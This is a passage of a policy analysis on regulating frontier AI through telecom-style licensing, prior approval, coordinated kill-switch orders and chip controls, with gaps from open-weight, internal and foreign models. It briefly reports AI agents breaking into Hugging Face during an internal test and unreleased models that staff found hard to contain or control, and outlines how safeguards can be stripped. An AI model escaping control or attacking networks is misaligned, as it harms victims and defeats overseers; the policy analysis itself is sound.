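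Some of these laws might cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they also train models. But that would be a poor reason for covering their hosting businesses, since an independent inference provider running the same model would not be covered.

### Where data centres already need a telecom regulator's approval

China licenses compute providers much as it licenses telephone companies. Businesses need a telecom licence to sell data-centre or public cloud services, and the official catalogue of telecom services has covered cloud computing under its data-centre category since 2016. Foreign companies have generally been unable to hold this licence, so Chinese partners operate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services there. In 2024 the government began to relax the limits on foreign ownership in a few pilot areas.

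The licence gives the state strong control over hosts, which must refuse to carry unregistered websites. But although China already licensed every large data centre, it found that it needed another procedure to check AI models. Companies offering generative AI to the public must complete a separate security assessment and registration with the internet regulator.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would have Ofcom, the telecom regulator, supervise data centres jointly with the government's technology department. It would cover most data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, but those that a company runs only for itself would be covered only at ten megawatts or more. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in January 2026, but the detailed duties depend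 on regulations to be made after it becomes law.

Ofcom's inspectors would check whether the servers were secure and the power stayed on, but a data centre could do well on both and still run a model capable of breaking into hardened networks. The British plan would still give the government a list of large sites and a contact at each one. The bill would also let ministers direct regulated companies to act against a threat to national security, possibly by disconnecting a customer.

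### FCC fines after the Supreme Court's ruling

A regulator that can approve or stop a model also needs a way to penalize companies that ignore its decisions. AT&T and Verizon sued over their FCC fines and established that the agency's fines are weaker than they look.

AT&T and Verizon had sold customers' locations, through middlemen, to services such as roadside assistance. News reports in 2018 revealed security breaches, and in 2024 the FCC fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both companies paid, then argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial before the government could punish them.

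In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (Supreme Court, 2026), decided on 4 June, the Court ruled for the FCC, but only because its fines are not binding. A company that is fined does not have to pay or respond. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and must prove the whole case again to a jury. Until it wins, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost a similar case in 2024 because it could collect its penalties directly, for instance from someone's wages.

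According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial. That would make agencies more dependent on the Justice Department, which may have other priorities. Congress could avoid this by letting agencies bring their own lawsuits.

The AI bills have much larger fines. A developer that defied an emergency order for 90 days would face up to $900 million under the July FRONTIER bill ($10 million a day) and up to $1.8 billion under the Kill Switch Act ($20 million a day). Under the July FRONTIER bill, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general would pursue civil penalties for reporting and verification failures, normally in court. According to Roll Call, the Kill Switch Act would allow Homeland Security to charge a company up to $2 million a day for having no switch. If the department could collect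 that money without a jury trial, the penalty would probably be vulnerable to legal challenge.

A fine is too slow when a model must be stopped immediately. The location-data cases took eight years to get from the news reports to the Supreme Court. Courts have historically granted injunctions, which order someone to do or stop doing something, without a jury. An AI law should therefore let the government ask a judge for an immediate order and seek fines afterward. Withdrawing permission to operate is also faster than collecting a fine. China Telecom had to leave the business while its appeal was pending.

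### What prior approval would cost

Approval before release has a great advantage over all of these penalties because it comes before the harm. It also makes delay a problem for the developer, which has a good reason to give testers what they need if it must wait until they are satisfied. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing in a letter published by ARI (2026) that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow.

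The main warning from telecom history is that decisions on permission to operate can take years. MCI applied in 1963 to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis, and AT&T opposed it. The FCC approved the link in 1969, and service began in 1972. China Mobile's US subsidiary applied for permission in 2011 and was refused in 2019. Equipment certification is much faster, mainly because a laboratory can measure whether a phone exceeds a radio limit, while any competitor can dispute whether a new service meets the standard of "public convenience and necessity".

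Approving a model falls in between. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that testers can measure hacking ability repeatably, but other dangers have no comparable test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to OpenAI's proposed federal framework because the framework's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, "rely on methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". Without agreed tests, a regulator that had to approve models would either approve them with little scrutiny or delay them on instinct.

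Measurement is therefore the weakest of the four conditions for a telecom rule here. Reach is good for the large American developers, and testers with full access can observe a model well before customers use it. Approval works whether or not the harm comes from customers, so it suits AI better than most of telecom regulators' tools.

The bills so far look like a modest barrier to new entrants. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill as saying it focuses on "only the handful of companies" at the top. The bigger problem may be that the thresholds leave out a dangerous newcomer. The heavier duties in the July version depended on both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $5 billion developing a model but had no product to sell would not have needed a published safety framework,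 an annual audit or a verifier. The Kill Switch Act would generally exempt a company earning less than $500 million a year from AI. Congress should drop the revenue tests, because it is spending that matters for safety.

Capture is a more serious worry. Under the July FRONTIER bill, each developer would choose and hire its own verifier, as the companies are doing with their auditors under the White House accord. A verifier that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report annually on the verifiers' independence, but those reports would be more likely to reveal a problem than to fix it. The FCC has had a related problem with equipment testing, because about three-quarters of the electronics it regulates were tested in laboratories in China. In 2025 it voted to exclude laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries.

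A regulator could assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. Government evaluators, as in SAFE AI, would not depend on a contract, but they might hope for a job at a company they evaluate. They would also need protection from political pressure, because a president could otherwise hold up one developer's model and approve a model from a friendlier developer.

The companies also influence the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that a draft Anthropic circulated in Congress would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Similarly, the July FRONTIER bill would have made its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could not have used export controls for that purpose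 as it did in June.

That trade may be worth making. Under the July bill, a developer facing an emergency order would get written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date. It would also get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. These protections also make favouritism easier to spot. But Congress should give them up only in return for a power that the government can use in time, and the bill defines catastrophe too narrowly to provide one.

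In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a compromise that would let the government block certain models and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

The law can also cause delay. Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. In the UK institute's tests, AI went from a first success on a weakly defended network to repeated success on a hardened one in about eight months. Congress could shorten the wait by covering hacking first, since tests for it already exist, and adding other dangers as testers learn to measure them.

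Once the system was working, the regulator would need a deadline for each decision. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would suit an ordinary phone but not an AI model with powerful hacking abilities. A better default would let the developer offer the model to a small group of vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while testing continued.

Requiring approval before release would still miss some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, so the requirement would not yet have applied to that model. SAFE AI's rule on internal use comes closer to covering this case, but it would also need to address the conditions under which a company tests a model with its safeguards off.

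### Stopping a model that several companies run

Suppose attackers are using an American developer's model to break into power companies. The developer runs the model in Texas and Ireland. Amazon also serves it to customers from data centres in Virginia and Frankfurt, and an inference provider in Japan runs its own copy under licence. The Secretary of Homeland Security then orders a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act.

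The developer can stop its own servers in Texas and Ireland within minutes because it controls both sites, even though the Irish government has not issued an order.

Amazon's copies are harder to shut down, because developers can't enter the accounts where Amazon runs their models and have to ask Amazon to do it. Amazon would very probably agree, but someone there has to receive the message, believe it and act on it. A law that also covered hosts would let the Secretary send the order directly to Amazon. As an American company, Amazon would have to obey it for copies in Frankfurt too, although its German customers might have claims under German law.

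The Secretary has no such authority over the Japanese company. The developer could cancel the licence and sue, but that might take months. It would do better to encrypt the parameters before supplying the model, so that the host's machines need a new digital key at regular intervals. If an order came, the developer could then stop issuing keys. With a daily key, the Japanese copy could run for almost 24 hours after the order, which is long enough for a complete attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the UK institute's test network took 15.4 hours. An hourly key would prevent this, but a fault in the key system would then cut off every customer within the hour. The chips would also have to keep the decrypted parameters hidden from the host, or the host could copy them.

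Timing matters even among companies that cooperate. Many customers use routers that send requests to another host when one fails. If Amazon stopped at 1 p.m. and the Japanese provider at midnight, the routers would send requests from Amazon's customers, including the attackers, to the Japanese provider for eleven hours. The hosts should therefore stop at the same time, and the router operators should get the order too.

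A complete stop could also do harm, for example if a hospital's software depended on the model. Throttling is less disruptive, and at a tenth of the normal speed, a 15.4-hour attack would take more than six days, which might give defenders time to find the intruder. But throttling would slow the hospital's software just as much, and an attacker could open more accounts and work on several targets at once. If the safeguards still worked, blocking the model's hacking tools or switching customers to an older model would often be a better first step.

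The June export controls show why a narrow order needs preparation. If Anthropic had been able to tell which users the order covered, it might not have had to suspend everyone. Providers that kept verified customer codes could cut off one group without affecting the rest. They should also practise shutdowns. A regulator could run a drill twice a year, time how long each host took to stop a test copy, and require fixes from those that took too long.

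Other governments may resist American orders to shut down models they use. Politico notes that they have become wary of Washington's apparent control over models used around the world, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch". If Japan feared losing a model its hospitals relied on, it might insist on a copy that no American company could turn off, which would make a shutdown order less effective. An agreement in advance would help. Under it, the American government could share its evidence, and Japan's could issue its own order to the Japanese host, with exceptions for essential services. The European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

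All of this assumes that the developer knows where the copies are. If an employee of the Japanese host had taken a copy of the parameters home in October, the attacks could continue even if every company on the list obeyed the order at noon on Monday.

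## Dangerous capabilities outside any regulated provider's service

A stolen copy of a model is hard to shut down because no regulated company runs it. Plenty of lawful AI use is also beyond regulators' reach. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private machines. A developer can build its own data centres, or keep a model for its own staff. A customer can buy from a company in a country with different rules. These cases put in doubt the first condition for a telecom rule, that the activity passes through a provider the state can reach. But the gaps differ greatly in size and in how easily a law could close them.

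### Open-weight models on private hardware

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They concluded in November that these models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them, so a regulator would not find these models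 in sales records. A compute provider that rents servers to such a company knows who the customer is but ordinarily not which model is running, and a company that owns its servers has no compute provider for a regulator to ask.

Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory, which are all harmless uses. The adoption figures show how easily a downloadable model spreads without leaving a record, but not how dangerous it is.

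The evidence about hacking is more worrying. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, could build complete software exploits on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations only five months earlier. The developer that made the comparison competes with Zhipu. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separately called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but that doesn't confirm that it equals Mythos Preview.

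If the comparison is roughly right, Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders about five months to repair their software before anyone could download a similar tool. That time was useful, but the restrictions didn't provide lasting control over the capability.

Running a large open-weight model takes serious hardware, though not much by the standards of export controls. DeepSeek's V3, from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each they fill 671 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory:

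671 ÷ 80 ≈ 8.4

Nine chips can therefore hold the model, and a practical system might use sixteen. The November 2026 US export rule on renting chips applies only from about 760 chips. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, sixteen chips cost $32 an hour.

Whoever runs a private copy faces no identity check and has no account that a provider could close. The developer's built-in safeguards don't help much, because they can be removed with a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House committees. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An attacker can run such a model privately or use DeepSeek's own service in China. In either case, Korean investigators would have no domestic inference provider to question.

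### How a model improves after release

A government could test an open-weight model before release and find it safe, but that finding could be wrong a year later. Goemans and colleagues describe several ways to increase a model's abilities without training a better model.

The simplest is to spend more computing on each task. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

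1 − 0.95ⁿ

That gives a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and over 99 percent in 100. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repeated attempts also help only if success can be recognised, which is often easy in hacking, where a login either works or doesn't.

Extra computation can also help a small model catch up with a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters generated many answers to each problem and repeatedly combined them. The model performed about as well as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. At two bytes per parameter, the Qwen model needs 8 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop.

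Tools and scaffolding add to a model's capabilities. Scaffolding is the software around a model that feeds it information, keeps notes and carries out the steps it proposes. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Good scaffolding takes skill to design, but anyone can copy a published design. A few organisations also have assets that developers can't use in their tests, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

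When someone finds a better technique, an inference provider can adjust its filters or limit how much computing a customer may use on a task. Nobody can do this for copies already on private machines. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. For an open-weight release, that period should be several years, since the developer can't take the model back.

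### Developers that own their data centres

A rule for companies that rent out computing power would miss developers that own theirs, as Google does. It could therefore miss many of the world's largest training runs.

Heim and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2024 by counting companies that supply computing mainly to themselves, such as Meta, as compute providers, so that a developer can't avoid a provider's duties by calling its use internal.

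That fixes the definition, but a regulator would still lose an independent source of records when a developer owns its chips. A provider that rents chips to a developer keeps its own bills and usage records and has little reason to risk a penalty by falsifying them. A developer that owns its chips reports its own computing, so a regulator would have to check those reports against electricity bills and chip purchases, and sometimes inspect the site.

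Size thresholds can also be too generous to private sites. The British data-centre bill, for example, exempts sites below ten megawatts that a company runs only for itself. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site just under ten megawatts can hold about 7,000 chips. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip:

7,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 2.8 × 10^18 operations per second

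10^25 ÷ (2.8 × 10^18) ≈ 3.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 41 days

A company could train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk in six weeks at a site the bill left out. Leaving out such sites is consistent with the bill's purpose, which is to keep essential services secure, but the resulting list would be a poor guide to where companies train powerful models.

### Models that stay inside the company

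A model that only its developer uses has no customers to identify, overhear or treat fairly, so rules about customers miss it completely.

By late 2026 the most capable models were in this position. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People in both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal and whether to train new ones at all.

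The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test scores, so the size of the lead is unclear. But some evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open for more than 150 years. Mathematical ability isn't dangerous in itself, but an unreleased OpenAI model also took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

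Keeping a model internal protects the public from malicious customers, but not from thieves, the developer's own staff or the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer using a powerful model to make money on financial markets. Part of the risk comes from the company's staff and other systems, so even a thorough test of the model would miss some of it.

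Some people propose that developers keep their best models in-house and give outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science. An inspector who examined only what customers could buy would then never see the most dangerous model.

### Providers in another country

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that as many as four countries can have a claim over one request to a model, because the user, the provider's headquarters, the data centre and the chip maker may each be in a different country.

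How much a government misses depends on which of these it controls. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, so it can reach most of the leading developers, and its November export rule covers foreign data centres that use American chips. Most countries have no frontier developer, so for them nearly every frontier model is a foreign service.

Those countries still have some leverage over companies that want to sell to their businesses. The EU's AI Act uses that leverage by covering foreign developers that offer models in Europe. It works on a company with offices and corporate customers, but has little effect on a provider that sells anonymously to anyone who pays. Heim and colleagues think their scheme for compute providers could succeed only if many countries adopted it, because AI work would otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

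The Chinese government may narrow the gap for its own reasons. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions would not affect copies people abroad had already downloaded.

### Ansari's test of twenty controls

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, is a systematic attempt by Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, to identify controls that could apply when people use a model rather than when a developer trains it. Of the twenty it lists, six monitor use, seven verify companies' claims about it, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rated each control's readiness on a four-point scale, mainly from the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter review of Amazon's.

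Fifteen of the twenty controls already have a commercial basis. Providers count customers' tokens, authenticate accounts, filter answers, limit the rate of requests and suspend customers, mostly for billing and to prevent abuse. Two more need a few years of engineering, and another two need research. Ansari classes the last, measuring the energy and cost of each request for oversight, as speculative. A high rating means only that the underlying technology is in production, not that an outside auditor could rely on it.

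Ansari then assessed each control against twelve opponents, defined by combining three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, the organisation that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen controls are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a state-level user. Against a state that runs the model itself, three controls offer partial protection and the other seventeen are inadequate.

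That last result is almost true by definition, because most of the controls belong to a commercial platform and a state with its own machines doesn't need the platform. The paper gives rate limits partial credit on the ground that the state would have to cross a platform's boundary to reach commercial scale. That may be generous, since a state can do serious damage without commercial scale.

The exact counts may be unreliable because one author assigned all the ratings. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven controls and agreed on five. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted for more and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With so few items, changing a single rating would have moved the higher figure by about 0.13. The scores against the twelve opponents matter more for policy, but nobody re-rated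 them. Ansari also based the ratings on commercial providers and treated models on private machines as a limit on the controls' coverage.

The general pattern is still believable. Controls at commercial providers work best against people with modest skills and budgets, who are also the least able to run a powerful model themselves.

### Private networks and internet calling

Telecom regulators have tolerated similar gaps. In 1959 the FCC let companies build microwave links for their own use, and CALEA, the American wiretapping law, exempts private networks. The exemption did little harm because private networks mostly connected a company's own offices and staff, and calls to anyone else usually had to pass through a regulated carrier.

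Internet calling was a bigger challenge. In February 2004 the FCC ruled that Free World Dialup, a free service whose members could call each other over the internet, was an unregulated information service. But companies such as Vonage were already selling internet calling as a replacement for the home telephone. The FCC brought these companies under its rules one duty at a time, starting with emergency calls and interception in 2005, then universal service payments in 2006. Services that carried calls only between their own users, as WhatsApp does now, mostly stayed outside. The EU's 2018 telecom code went further by placing some security duties on messaging apps, even those that didn't use telephone numbers.

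The EU could do this because WhatsApp, though outside the old definitions, belonged to a company that regulators could find. Developers that own their data centres or keep models internal pose the same kind of problem. They are large, well-known companies, and a legislature can cover them by changing a definition. Changing a definition won't help with a downloaded copy on an attacker's machine, or a provider in a country that refuses to cooperate.

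### Training still needs large clusters

One objection to worrying about these gaps is that the most capable models still come from thousands of chips in a few places. Goemans and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that the model itself may still be the main constraint because the best-known demonstrations of scaffolding, including Big Sleep, relied on frontier or near-frontier models.

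Dangerous capabilities can exist outside any regulated provider's service, which is a good reason to keep watching large training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are less than a sixtieth the size of DeepSeek's V3, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up as frontier models grow. For now, a secret frontier training run would probably need a large site that somebody could notice.

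But a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. If the best model in April could break into a hospital's network, that network is no safer in September because better models have appeared. Goemans and colleagues answer the objection similarly, arguing that as widely available models improve, more people become able to do harm, even if only a few have access to the best models. A government with authority over the developer can act between the start of training and the release of the parameters, after which anyone with about a dozen chips can run the model.

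### Controls built into chips

Hardware measures could reach some computing that no provider rents out. In the April paper, Ansari rated twenty of them. One of the more practical is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

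If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several dozen servers could cover the world, and one estimate that Ansari cites puts the cost at less than $1 million over several years. This would help governments find smuggled chips, but not learn what the chips were doing.

Chips that count their own operations, or that need regular renewal under offline licensing, are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that these features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if chip makers had started in December 2026, the features would not be widespread until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By contrast, Zhipu took about five months to match Mythos Preview, if the comparison is right.

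Off-switches would be most useful against a large private data centre, where a government could identify the chips and show why it wanted them to stop. They would do much less against a laptop or a dozen older chips without the feature. Countries that import chips will object to letting foreign governments disable them. The approach also depends on a few manufacturers, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips. If China builds enough factories of its own, American rules about chip design will stop covering much of the computing that most worries the US government.

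### Duties on the developer as a company

Placing duties on the developer itself would close two of the gaps much sooner. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The law would apply regardless of who owned the chips or whether the model had customers. It could require the company to test models before internal use, protect them from theft and watch for sabotage by staff. Using a spending threshold would also avoid giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, which they would have if duties began only when they found one.

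Goemans and colleagues warn that rules on companies can favour established firms or turn into paperwork, and that they work poorly for open-weight models. A spending threshold could also miss a company that spent $300 million on a model with strong hacking abilities and then published its parameters. A developer of any size should therefore have to let government testers try a powerful model before releasing its parameters. The testers should have good tools and a version with the safeguards removed, because an attacker would use the model that way.

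Such a rule would burden companies within the government's reach, while Zhipu could carry on publishing. That matters to the two House committees, which want more American open-weight models so that businesses have an alternative to Chinese ones. The rule would be compatible with that aim if the tests held back only models with exceptional hacking or biological abilities, since a business like Airbnb doesn't need those abilities to summarise its support calls.

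A government that can't regulate a model may still be able to regulate something else an attacker needs. Goemans and colleagues mention that the US government's AI plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders. If all suppliers had to screen, someone who planned a biological weapon with a private model might still have to get an order approved. Hacking has no equivalent supplier to regulate, so the best protection is to patch software quickly, in the months between a restricted release such as Mythos Preview and the first downloadable model that can do the same work.
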